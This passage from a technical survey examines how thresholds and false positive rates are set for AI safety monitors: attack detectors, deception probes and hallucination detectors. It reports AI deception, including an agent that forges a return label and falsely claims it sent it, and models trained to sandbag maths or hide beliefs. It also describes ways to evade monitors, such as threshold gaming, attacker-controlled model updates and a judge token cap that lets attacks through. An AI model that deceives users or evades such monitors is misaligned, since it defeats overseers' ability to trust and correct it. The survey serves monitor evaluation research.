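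An online method by Gibbs and Candès (2021) doesn't need exchangeability. Applied to false alarms, it raises the threshold after each one and lowers it slightly after each harmless case that passes. At a target of 1%, each increase is 99 times as large as each decrease, so they balance when 1% of harmless cases trigger an alarm. This controls the long-run average FPR, but the rate can be far too high for a while after a sudden change. Someone also has to find out promptly which alarms were false. An attacker could exploit the method by sending many harmless prompts that trigger alarms, then attacking once the threshold has risen.

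### Drift alarms

A drift alarm signals when a company should recalibrate. Leong's version compares the last 100 scores with a fixed set of reference scores and goes off when the largest gap between their cumulative distributions passes a threshold. The method assumes that the reference scores represent normal traffic and that a harmful change will show up in the overall distribution.

It detected 86.8% of the simulated shifts without raising an alarm on a matching stream that had no shift. With a 100-prompt window, the average delay was about 40 prompts. But this was an easy test, because the shifted streams consisted mostly of harmful prompts and the reference prompts were harmless. If attacks rose from 0.1% to 0.2% of real traffic, a window of 100 prompts would usually contain no attacks before or after the change.

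The drift alarm's own threshold can also fail on traffic that differs from the data used to set it. The false-alarm rate was 5.4 times higher on varied production traffic until Leong recalibrated the alarm on representative data.

Drift alarms also react to changes that don't matter. Shire and Kim compared three checks across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, counting a threshold as damaged if its FPR had at least doubled or had fallen to half or less:

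| Check after an update | Damaged thresholds caught | Undamaged thresholds wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC | 1.9% | 0% |
| Any change in the distribution of harmless scores | 96.6% | 45.7% |
| Share of stored harmless prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 11.4% |

Counting how many stored harmless prompts score above the threshold is the simplest of the three methods and seems the best default after an update. It can't detect a change in what users send, because the stored prompts stay the same. A company therefore also needs to check recent traffic.

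### Why controlling false alarms doesn't guarantee detection

These repairs mostly use harmless cases, but the TPR depends on how attacks score. Shire and Kim reset the Mistral probe's threshold, which brought its FPR back to 1%, but its TPR was 35.1%, down from 39.6% before the update. The update had made the probe slightly worse at separating harmful prompts from the highest-scoring harmless ones, and moving the threshold could not undo that.

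Attacks can also change while harmless traffic stays the same. Shire and Kim acted as an attacker who controls a model update and wants the probe to miss one category of harm. For one of the three categories they targeted, three of five attempts substantially reduced detection without triggering either the AUROC check or a check based on harmless scores. Testing the probe on a small set of labelled harmful prompts, kept out of the attack's training data, revealed every successful attempt. Shire and Kim designed this test after seeing the attack, and no attacker tried to evade it.

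A technical limit can have the same effect by accident. Leong used OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, as a judge and capped the number of tokens it could produce. Half of the harmless prompts got a valid score at a cap of 46 tokens, but it took a cap of 117 for half of the harmful prompts with an adversarial suffix to get one. At a cap between the two, the judge scores most harmless prompts normally but returns no valid score for most of the attacks. If the software records a missing score as a low one, the FPR looks fine while those attacks get through.

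Conformal risk control can also limit misses if the company has a set of labelled attacks. With 200 attacks and a limit of 20%, the threshold may miss at most 39 of them. This assumes that future attacks will be exchangeable with those 200, but attackers have a strong incentive to change their methods. The limit on misses may also conflict with the false-alarm budget. The example monitor has an FPR of about 6.8% when it misses 20% of attacks, so no threshold can meet both that limit and an FPR of 1%.

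## Deception monitors: how one calibration step changed a headline result

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a probe that caught 96% of lies in a role-playing test at a stated false positive rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the probe in 2026, they could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. Correcting the mistake changed only the threshold, but it lowered the share of lies caught to 73.2%.

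### Percentiles of tokens and of responses

Apollo's probe is a linear classifier on a model's activations. The researchers told a model to be either honest or deceptive, then gave it the beginning of a true statement, which it could still have finished truthfully or falsely. They trained the probe to detect which instruction the model had received. The probe scores a new response by averaging its scores for each token. The threshold should be set so that 1% of the model's answers to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, score above it.

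Finding that threshold means averaging the token scores within each Alpaca answer, then taking the 99th percentile of the averages. The released code instead pooled the token scores from all the answers and took their 99th percentile. A 200-token answer therefore counted 20 times as much as a 10-token answer.

Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 answers:

| Answers | Number | Tokens in each | Share of all tokens | Token scores | Average score of an answer |
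|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 950 | 200 | 99.7% | Half are 0, half are 2 | 1 |
| Short | 50 | 10 | 0.3% | Similar throughout the answer | Evenly spread from 3 to 5 |

The top 1% of the pool is about 1,900 tokens. The short answers supply only 500 of them, so the 99th percentile falls among the tokens of the long answers, and the threshold is 2. But the monitor compares that threshold with each answer's average, and all 50 short answers have averages above 2, so the FPR is 5% instead of 1%. Flagging only ten of the 1,000 answers would require a threshold of about 4.6. The pooled threshold therefore catches any lie with an average between 2 and 4.6, which the correct threshold would miss.

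Pooling can also make the threshold too high. Without the short answers, the pooled threshold would still be 2, but every answer would average 1, so the monitor would never flag any of them. In Apollo's case, the TPR fell after the correction, so the pooled threshold must have been too low. Cooney and colleagues did not report whether short answers were the reason. A few extreme tokens in some answers could also have made it too low, since they can raise an answer's average while making up less than 1% of the pool.

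A rough calculation suggests how far off the threshold was. If the scores of Alpaca answers and lies were normally distributed with equal spreads, a probe that catches 73.2% of lies at a 1% FPR would have to flag about 12% of Alpaca answers to catch 96% of lies. Counting the fresh Alpaca answers that scored above the frozen threshold would have revealed an error that large.

Apollo's researchers had warned that their thresholds were unstable and that a small change, such as moving the probe to another layer, could change the TPR a lot. Cooney and colleagues, though, remark that one might not have expected the difference in calibration to matter much.

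### False alarms per turn, detections per run

The unit of calibration can differ from the unit of the test even when the code is correct. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had nine AI models carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps. Each task included something that might tempt the model to mislead the user. In one run, an agent had to forward a return label to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and told the user it had sent the printable label.

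They then trained probes to detect misleading reports and tested them on runs by Gemini models. Each run's score is the highest score among its tokens.

| What the probes look for | Misleading runs | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 2% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 37 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| False claims, omissions and evasions | 39 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

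If scores were normally distributed with equal spreads, an AUROC of 0.979 would give a TPR of about 71% at a 1% FPR. At that FPR, the probe for false claims caught only 7 of 37 runs (18.9%, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 34%), so the small sample can't explain the whole shortfall. At a 2% FPR the probe caught 14 more runs, for a total of 21. A company that chose casually between the two FPR limits could therefore change the number of lies it caught by a factor of three.

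These FPRs are per harmless turn, while the TPRs are per run, and runs average 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a monitor with a 1% FPR per turn would flag 15% of harmless 16-turn runs.

If the researchers calculated the AUROC on whole runs, the true share of harmless runs above the 1% threshold must be much lower. Any harmless run above that threshold scores higher than the 81.1% of misleading runs below it. An AUROC of 0.979 means that only 2.1% of pairs of one harmless and one misleading run are in the wrong order, so at most 0.021 / 0.811, or 2.6%, of harmless runs can be above the threshold. The same calculation gives a limit of 4.9% for the threshold labelled 2%. Someone planning to review whole runs would still need the measured rate.

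Zhang and colleagues also replayed Gemini's transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probes on that model's activations. The probes therefore never read the activations of Gemini, which wrote the report. This method can work if the transcript contains a contradiction, such as a failed tool call followed by a claim of success, but it can't show what Gemini internally represented as true.

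### Prompted lies and trained lies

In their main study, Cooney and colleagues asked whether lie detectors that work on models told to lie also work on models trained to lie. They compared four:

- Apollo's probe.
- A "Did-You-Lie" probe. It asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at its yes or no.
- A classifier that asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the response and uses the probabilities of its answers.
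- The GPT-5.5 Pro judge, which also sees the model's written reasoning.

To test the detectors on prompted lies, the researchers took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt and asked them again with either one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying. They tested 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

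The trained lies came from 13 modified versions of Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each had a hidden behaviour, such as inventing citations or deliberately getting maths questions wrong, that it reasoned about in writing but denied when asked. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
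| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge's balanced accuracy on the trained lies was 0.82. (The study's results for individual models differ somewhat from these medians. Apollo's probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.95 on one of the unmodified Qwen models and 0.84 on the other, so its fall is large either way.)

Training was not the only cause of the decline. Cooney and colleagues also prompted an unmodified Qwen 3.5 27B to hold a belief about the user's gender and deny it. Apollo's probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68 on these lies, so it struggles with them even when they come from a prompt rather than training. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85 on the same lies, which suggests that training caused that probe's decline.

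### How much of the fall comes from the threshold

The balanced accuracy of Apollo's probe fell by 0.33, while its AUROC fell by only 0.16. It is tempting to conclude that the probe still worked and the threshold was in the wrong place. The AUROC limits how much any threshold could have achieved, though. If scores were normally distributed with equal spreads, the limits would be:

| | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
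|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Balanced accuracy at the best threshold | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Balanced accuracy at an FPR of exactly 1% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Balanced accuracy reported | 0.85 | 0.52 |

On the trained lies, the best threshold would have raised balanced accuracy from 0.52 to about 0.68, recovering about half of the drop. The rest of the drop comes from worse ranking.

Even the recoverable half would be little use in deployment, because the threshold that gives a balanced accuracy of 0.68 flags 32% of honest answers. At an FPR of exactly 1%, the probe would catch about 8% of lies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54, close to the reported 0.52. The Alpaca threshold may therefore have been almost right for a 1% FPR, but the probe ranked the lies too poorly to be useful at that rate.

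The result for prompted lies is harder to explain. A balanced accuracy of 0.85 is slightly above what the normal model allows at any threshold, and far above the 0.66 it predicts at an FPR of 1%. Either many of the lies had unusually high scores, or the Alpaca threshold flagged well over 1% of the honest trivia answers. For any one model, a reader who knows the TPR can check, because

FPR = 1 + TPR − 2 × balanced accuracy.

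Threshold placement also affects the comparison between detectors. On the trained lies, Apollo's probe and the Did-You-Lie probe had the same median AUROC, 0.75, but balanced accuracies of 0.52 and 0.65. Cooney and colleagues conclude that, of the detectors that don't read the reasoning, the Did-You-Lie probe kept the most signal. That is true by balanced accuracy, but by AUROC it tied with Apollo's probe.

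Sometimes the threshold accounts for nearly all of a probe's poor performance. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar probe on Llama 3.3 70B, using lies from the Liars' Bench benchmark. In one of the benchmark's datasets, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, though it has been shown to know it. The probe ranked these lies well, with an AUROC of 0.936, but at the threshold set on Alpaca it flagged none of the 139. Its balanced accuracy was 0.50, whereas an ideal threshold would have given about 0.86 under the normal model.

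That dataset was an extreme case. For Llama, setting the threshold on each dataset instead of on Alpaca changed the average balanced accuracy across the benchmark's five datasets by only a few hundredths.

### Why the judge came out ahead

The judge's 0.82 is not directly comparable with the other results because its threshold was set by rule of thumb, while the other three detectors' thresholds were set to flag at most 1% of Alpaca answers.

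The way the researchers checked the test cases also favoured the judge. To make sure that a model believed the opposite of what it told the user, they discarded any response whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of that belief. The judge reads the same reasoning, so every lie left in the test came with evidence the judge could see. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this.

Their prompted test shows how much the judge depends on such evidence. Four of the models don't produce written reasoning before they answer:

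| Model | Judge, balanced accuracy | Apollo's probe, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.52 | 0.77 |

On most of the other models, the judge scored 0.95 or more. The judge could miss a model that lies without reasoning about it in writing, or one that has learned to keep its lies out of its reasoning.

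Probes can also beat a language model at the same FPR. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested monitors on AI agents that sabotage their tasks. At an FPR of 1%, the best probe for a large Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a language-model monitor did.

### Which honest answers to test against

Alpaca answers are convenient for calibration because they are plentiful and almost always honest. They are also mostly plain responses to plain requests, and a deployed monitor will see honest answers that look much more like lies. Al Zami and colleagues compared thresholds set on Alpaca with thresholds set on each test dataset's own honest answers. Their "persona" detector uses the difference in activations between playing deceptive and honest characters. The "knowledge" detector uses the difference between denying knowledge of easy facts and of unknowable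 ones. These are averages over the five datasets:

| Detector | Lies caught, Alpaca threshold | Honest test answers flagged, Alpaca threshold | Lies caught at 1% FPR on each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 28% | 3% | 32% |
| Persona | 41% | 3% | 47% |
| Knowledge | 34% | 23% | 21% |
| Persona and knowledge combined | 47% | 7% | 38% |

With the Alpaca threshold, the combined detector catches the most lies, but it flags 7% of the honest test answers. When each detector is allowed to flag only 1% of honest answers, the persona detector is clearly better. The trained probe catches slightly more lies under the 1% limit because the Alpaca threshold was too high on some datasets, including the one where the probe caught nothing.

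Even honest answers from the same dataset can be too easy to tell apart from lies. Al Zami and colleagues built another detector from characters who deny knowledge they have. Its balanced accuracy on the hazardous questions was 0.91. It flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest answers in which the model said it didn't know, because it had learned to recognise the words of a denial. Only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers were denials of that kind, so these false alarms hardly affected the score. If all the honest answers had been denials, its balanced accuracy would have been about 0.47.

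Role-play and fiction also cause false positives. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that a baseline deception probe flagged many harmless examples of a model writing fiction. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that two of Apollo's probes often flagged honest text with misleading surface features, including sarcasm, recitation and speech in a character's voice. A probe trained on instructions to be honest or deceptive may be partly detecting role-play.

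A deception monitor also needs to be tested on honest mistakes, because a monitor that flags them is detecting errors rather than lies. The equivalent for an agent is failing a task and truthfully reporting the failure, which Zhang and colleagues count as non-deceptive.

The most demanding comparison keeps the wording and format the same and changes only whether the answer matches the model's beliefs. Cooney and colleagues come close to this with their control questions. A model that hides its belief about the user's gender is also asked about the user's age and hair colour, where "I don't know" is the truth. A monitor that flags the false denials and the true ones equally often can't detect the lie.

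Controlled comparisons like this show whether a monitor detects lying at all, but a company should still set its threshold using honest answers from its own system. The false positive rates for easy answers and honest denials should be reported separately, because if they were pooled, thousands of easy answers would hide the fact that a monitor flags nearly every honest denial.

### Uncertain lie labels

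All of these metrics depend on the test labels being right. Cooney and colleagues checked a Liars' Bench dataset in which Llama 3.3 70B picks wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics. They used another model, trained not to refuse, to check the answers marked as correct. It rejected those answers in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The checking model makes mistakes too, but manual spot checks of the underlying question set found a comparably high error rate.

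Labels this poor would make even a perfect monitor look mediocre. Suppose 34% of the "lies" were really honest, 13% of the "honest" answers were really lies, and the errors were random. A monitor that flagged exactly the real lies would have a measured TPR of 66%, a measured FPR of 13% and a balanced accuracy of 0.765. Its AUROC would shrink as well, following

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − 0.34 − 0.13) × (true AUROC − 0.5),

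which also gives 0.765 when the true AUROC is 1.

The TPR at an FPR of 1% would fall far more. Lies mislabelled as honest make up 13% of the "honest" answers, and they get high scores. To bring the measured FPR down to 1%, the threshold has to rise until it excludes 12 in 13 of them. It then excludes the same share of the correctly labelled lies, and the measured TPR drops to about 5%. Calibrating on Alpaca avoids this problem because so few of its answers are lies, so it is worth keeping alongside harder comparisons.

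Labels can also be wrong about what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of open models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A model might only have learned to give a certain reply to a certain prompt. One model, trained to treat its user as female while hiding that belief, still assumed the user was male 23% of the time on new tasks.

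Asking a model about its hidden behaviours isn't enough to establish whether it has them. Without any special training, Llama 3.3 70B acknowledged hidden behaviours such as inventing citations or promoting itself in response to 17.5% to 20% of questions about them. The two Qwen models did so in response to at most 2.5%.

Some studies avoid the question of belief by labelling the instruction instead of the response. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often such a label matches actual lying, when half the prompts ask for honesty and half for deception:

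agreement = ½ × [(1 − lying rate when told to be honest) + lying rate when told to deceive].

If a model lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 60% when told to deceive, labels based on the instruction are right in 77.5% of cases, given equal numbers of each instruction. A probe could reach an AUROC of 1 against these labels by detecting the instruction, without detecting lies.

Zhang and colleagues take a third approach and label a run as deceptive if the agent's report misleads the user about what happened, whatever the agent intended. Their labels come from three votes by Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the probes learn to predict that model's labels. This definition suits a company that wants accurate reports from its agents, but results based on it can't be compared with results from studies that define lying by what the model believes.

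Better verification can also bias the test. To prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers have to elicit the belief, which is itself a form of lie detection. The lies that pass the check may therefore be easier to detect than those that fail it, and the most worrying lies would be the hardest to include in a test.

### The case for reporting AUROC alone

Researchers often train probes to find out how a model represents something, with no plan to deploy them. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, asked whether the direction in a model's activations that best detects a behaviour is also the one that best produces it when added to the activations. They trained five deception probes on Llama 3.1 8B. The probes differed in how they calculated the direction and which tokens they used:

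| Probe | AUROC, same kind of data | AUROC, new data | TPR at 1% FPR, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, mean over tokens | 1.000 | 0.722 | 7.5% |
| Difference of means, last token | 0.948 | 0.696 | 3.3% |
| Logistic regression, learned token weights | 1.000 | 0.685 | 5.5% |
| Difference of means, mean over tokens | 1.000 | 0.679 | 1.8% |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.996 | 0.571 | 2.3% |

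None of these probes would be useful as a monitor on the new data, but Bajwa and Poesio had good reasons to make AUROC their main metric. The two ways of calculating a direction produce scores on different scales, so no single threshold is fair to both, and a threshold from the training data might not suit the new data. Their question about directions also doesn't involve a false-alarm budget.

AUROC also made better use of their small test sets. One of the two new datasets had only 27 honest examples. A single false alarm there would give an FPR of 3.7%, so they reported no TPR at an FPR of 1% for that dataset. Even in the pooled data, the threshold was set using about 400 honest examples, and the difference between the two lowest TPRs, 1.8% and 2.3%, amounts to about two more lies detected.

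A TPR reported without the FPR can be much more misleading than an AUROC. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports the TPR of several probes at a default threshold of 0.5, next to their AUROCs. On the multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics, one probe caught 76% of the lies but had an AUROC of 0.31, so it usually scored honest answers higher than lies. With an AUROC that low, the probe must also have flagged at least 59% of the honest answers.

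AUROC alone is therefore enough for studying what a model represents, provided the honest examples rule out simpler explanations such as wording, but it isn't enough for choosing a monitor. On new data, two of Bajwa and Poesio's probes for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claims) had AUROCs of 0.879 and 0.861, but at an FPR of 1% the first caught 20% of the sycophantic replies and the second caught 5%.

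## Hallucination monitors: thresholds in the scores and in the labels

Attacks and lies are rare in most traffic, but factual errors can be very common. In one medical test, between 44% and 77% of the models' answers were wrong. Researchers often label answers for such a test by measuring how similar each one is to a reference answer and choosing a cut-off. A hallucination test can therefore have two thresholds, one for the monitor's scores and one for the labels, and reporting AUROC removes only the first.

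### When most answers are wrong

In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, Lawal, Oli and colleagues (2026) tested nine hallucination monitors on images from inside the digestive tract. Five vision-language models each answered 4,392 questions, such as which part of the gut an image showed. The share of hallucinated answers ranged from 44.1% to 76.5% across the models.

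At such high base rates, a monitor that doesn't work can still get a good AUPRC, because random scores give an AUPRC about equal to the base rate. These are two of the results:

| Monitor | Monitored model | Base rate | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadFlag | MedGemma 4B | 76.5% | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Average entropy | Lingshu 32B | 44.1% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

RadFlag samples ten more answers to the same question and checks whether they agree with the original. Average entropy measures how uncertain the model was about each token. The two methods have nearly the same AUPRC, although RadFlag usually gives correct answers higher scores than hallucinated ones. F1 is just as easy to inflate, since flagging every MedGemma answer gives an F1 of 0.87.

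Agreement between samples doesn't reveal a hallucination when the model repeats the same mistake. Lingshu labeled an image of the cecum "colon" in eight of ten samples, so a similar monitor, SelfCheckGPT, gave the wrong answer a low hallucination score. About a fifth of Lingshu's hallucinations had this level of agreement, and moving the threshold can't fix this problem.

Precision also looks good, since a monitor that flagged every MedGemma answer would be right 76.5% of the time. The share of unflagged answers that are wrong is more informative, because people will trust the unflagged answers. Lawal and colleagues discuss a threshold for clinician review that catches 80% of hallucinations. On MedGemma 4B, the missed 20% would make up 15.3% of all answers, while only 23.5% of all answers are correct. Even with no false alarms, 39% of the unflagged answers would therefore be wrong.

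The base rate also depends on the questions. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six monitors on four small models, using 50 questions from each of three datasets. The models got 93% of answers wrong on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and 74% wrong on Natural Questions, which come from Google searches. They got only 2.5% wrong on ARC-Challenge, which has multiple-choice science questions.

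AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate within one dataset, but pooling datasets with such different base rates can distort it. Over all 600 answers, Cherif's best monitor had an AUROC of 0.688. A program that scored answers only by their dataset, with TruthfulQA highest and ARC lowest, would have a pooled AUROC of 0.91 but an AUROC of 0.5 within each dataset. The AUROCs for each dataset are more informative, although those for ARC rest on just five hallucinations, all from one model.

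### A cut-off inside the labels

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, describe PALE, a monitor that reads a model's activations. They set its threshold at 0.15 but evaluate it by AUROC, which doesn't depend on that threshold. The AUROC does depend on the cutoff used to label the answers. Following earlier work, they count an answer as truthful only if its similarity to the reference answer exceeds 0.5. They measure similarity with BLEURT, a model trained to compare texts, and also report an evaluation that uses GPT-4o to judge it.

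Simpler measures count shared words, which can mislabel both correct and wrong answers. If the reference is "1912" and the model answers "The ship sank in 1912", only one of the answer's five words appears in the reference. The F1 for word overlap is therefore 0.33, and a cut-off of 0.5 labels this correct answer a hallucination. If the reference is "The ship sank in 1912" and the model answers "The ship sank in 1913", the F1 is 0.8 and the wrong answer is labelled correct. BLEURT is less crude, but it can also rate a well-worded error above an unusually worded correct answer.

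Here are eight invented answers with fixed monitor scores:

| Answer | Similarity to reference | Monitor's score | Really wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.10 | No |
| B | 0.81 | 0.30 | No |
| C | 0.66 | 0.20 | No |
| D | 0.58 | 0.70 | Yes |
| E | 0.45 | 0.90 | No |
| F | 0.38 | 0.40 | Yes |
| G | 0.22 | 0.60 | Yes |
| H | 0.10 | 0.80 | Yes |

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm at a score of 0.65 or more, so it flags D, E and H. Its measured performance depends on the similarity cut-off:

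| Cut-off for a correct answer | Labelled as hallucinations | AUROC | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | F, G, H | 0.67 | 33% | 40% |
| 0.5 | E, F, G, H | 0.88 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.6 | D, E, F, G, H | 1.00 | 60% | 0% |
| True labels | D, F, G, H | 0.75 | 50% | 25% |

Moving the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the AUROC from 0.67 to 1, although the monitor hasn't changed. No cut-off gives the true labels, because D is wrong but closer to the reference than E, which is right.

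In a large dataset, moving the cut-off slightly would relabel a smaller share of the answers, so the AUROC would usually change less. But collecting more answers doesn't correct a cut-off that mislabels a whole type of answer. For instance, it can label long correct answers as hallucinations because they share few words with short references. A monitor that gives long answers high scores would then appear to detect hallucinations when it had mostly detected length. Researchers who already have the similarities can recalculate the AUROC at several cut-offs with almost no extra work.

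Lawal and colleagues labelled answers using GREEN, a model built to evaluate radiology reports, which scores each answer from 0 to 1. They counted any answer scoring below 1 as a hallucination, the strictest possible cut-off. They call this intentionally conservative and acknowledge that GREEN may handle borderline answers badly, such as those that are imprecise but clinically acceptable. They tested no other cut-off, so it is unclear how much of the 44% to 77% consists of serious errors.

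ReXTrust, a probe, also had an advantage over the other eight monitors because it was the only one that the researchers trained on GREEN's labels. It could therefore learn patterns specific to GREEN's labelling as well as signs of real errors. ReXTrust had the highest AUROC on all five models, from 0.80 to 0.93, but its average lead of 19.5 points over the next-best monitor may overstate how much better it is at finding errors that a doctor would recognise.

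Training data can also contain a threshold. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a monitor for answers based on retrieved documents. They scored how well the documents support each name, number or phrase in an answer. In the training text, they tagged those that scored below a threshold, then trained a language model to reproduce the tags. The headline AUROC of 0.879 therefore depends partly on the threshold they applied before training.

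Using a language model to label answers avoids the similarity cut-off. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini label each response as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, then left the abstentions out of the evaluation. This makes sense for comparing correct answers with hallucinations, but a deployed monitor will also score replies such as "I don't know". A test without abstentions would miss false alarms like those Al Zami and colleagues found on honest denials.

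### From no threshold to a frozen one

*OpenHalDet* compares 16 monitors on 17 datasets, including summaries, computer code and tool use, with AUROC as the main metric, which needs no threshold.

Cherif goes a step further and chooses thresholds that maximise F1. To see whether they transfer, Cherif set them on one dataset and applied them to the others. The table gives the average F1 over the six monitors, with the F1 for flagging everything added for comparison:

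| Source of the threshold | ARC-Challenge | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Natural Questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| None, flag everything | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Flagging every answer would have given a higher F1 on both Natural Questions and TruthfulQA than using the thresholds that seem to transfer perfectly between them. Cherif attributes the pattern mainly to the different error rates and recommends a separate threshold for each domain.

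Cherif also used the labels to decide which monitors' scores to reverse. Three of the six tended to score correct answers higher than hallucinations, so Cherif reversed their scores. On ARC-Challenge, this raised the AUROC of semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, from 0.30 to 0.70. Cherif discloses the reversal and advises checking the direction on labelled data before using these methods. But the paper chose the direction using the same answers it used for the evaluation, so the reversed AUROCs are too optimistic for anyone who has to choose a direction in advance.

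Chen, Mahmood and Dras (2026), in *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?*, froze their thresholds before the test. Each item in their benchmark, VidHalLoc, has a correct answer about a video and a copy with one detail changed. For each of four dedicated monitors, they chose a single threshold on 100 validation items and kept it for 800 test items, across both tasks and all eight kinds of error. The goal was to accept the correct answer and reject the altered one as often as possible. They also had general-purpose models judge the answers, including Gemini 3 Flash:

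| Monitor | Both right, validation | Both right, test | TPR, test | FPR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIFA | 36.0% | 34.6% | 88.9% | 55.8% |
| Owl-Con | 38.0% | 33.1% | 59.3% | 32.5% |
| PAC-S | 13.0% | 7.3% | 56.9% | 52.3% |
| EMScore | 10.0% | 6.5% | 37.1% | 33.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 83.6% | 84.6% | 1.8% |

All four dedicated monitors did 1.4 to 5.8 percentage points worse on the test items than on the validation items, and the top two switched ranks. Neither ranking is reliable, because 100 validation items give a standard error of about 5 points and the top two differ by only 1.5 points on the test.

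Freezing a threshold prevents it from being tuned on the test labels, but doesn't make it suitable for use. FIFA flags more than half of the correct answers because the rule for choosing its threshold puts no limit on the FPR. Gemini 3 Flash catches almost as many altered answers as FIFA with an FPR of 1.8%.

Tossing a coin for each version would judge both correctly in 25% of items. EMScore's threshold did so in only 6.5%, because EMScore gives the two versions very similar scores. Yet it scored the correct version higher in 62% of items. A monitor that can pick the better of two answers may therefore be of little use for judging one answer by itself.

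Chen and colleagues used one threshold for every kind of item, whereas Cherif recommends one for each domain. A benchmark for checking claims against source documents faces the same choice if it combines several datasets, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose it averages balanced accuracy over two datasets. Monitor A has an AUROC of 0.95 on both, but all its scores are 1.5 standard deviations higher on one of them, perhaps because the documents are longer. Monitor B has an AUROC of 0.92 on both and its scores don't shift. If all the scores are normally distributed with equal spreads, the best possible results are:

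| | One threshold per dataset | One shared threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 87.8% | 81.6% |
| Monitor B | 84.0% | 84.0% |

Monitor A is the better choice for a company that will collect labelled examples for each new type of document, and Monitor B for one that will apply a single threshold to whatever documents its users upload.

### Comparing monitors with a text baseline

Some hallucination datasets contain correct and false answers that their creators prepared, rather than a model's own mistakes. Researchers feed these answers to a model and read its activations. A probe can then do well by detecting how the false answers were written. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tried to measure how much this inflates results. They tested 22 methods on six datasets with Llama 3.3 70B, and a few of the methods on 11 more models.

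Their text baseline measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, giving more weight to rare words, and doesn't use the model. They treated a result as a likely artefact of the dataset if the method's AUROC was within 0.05 of the baseline's. They counted a high AUROC as validated only if it beat the baseline by more than 0.05 and its 95% interval was entirely above 0.80.

The table compares the baseline with two probes. The researchers' own probe, DRIFT, uses the changes in activations between layers. SAPLMA, from 2023, uses the activations of a single layer.

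| Dataset | Who wrote the answers | Text baseline | DRIFT | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Dataset's creators | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| MedHallu | Dataset's creators | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA | Dataset's creators | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Legal | Dataset's creators | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| RAGTruth | A model | – | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| HaluBench | A model | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu list checks on eight AUROCs above 0.85. Only three passed, all on HaluBench: 0.915 for DRIFT, 0.966 for a probe that compares activations before and after the answer, and 0.956 for a combination of four methods that includes both. They say the probe needs prepared answers, which HaluBench isn't supposed to have, so DRIFT's result is the easiest to trust. SAPLMA's 0.911 isn't among the eight, but it beats the baseline by almost as much as DRIFT's result does.

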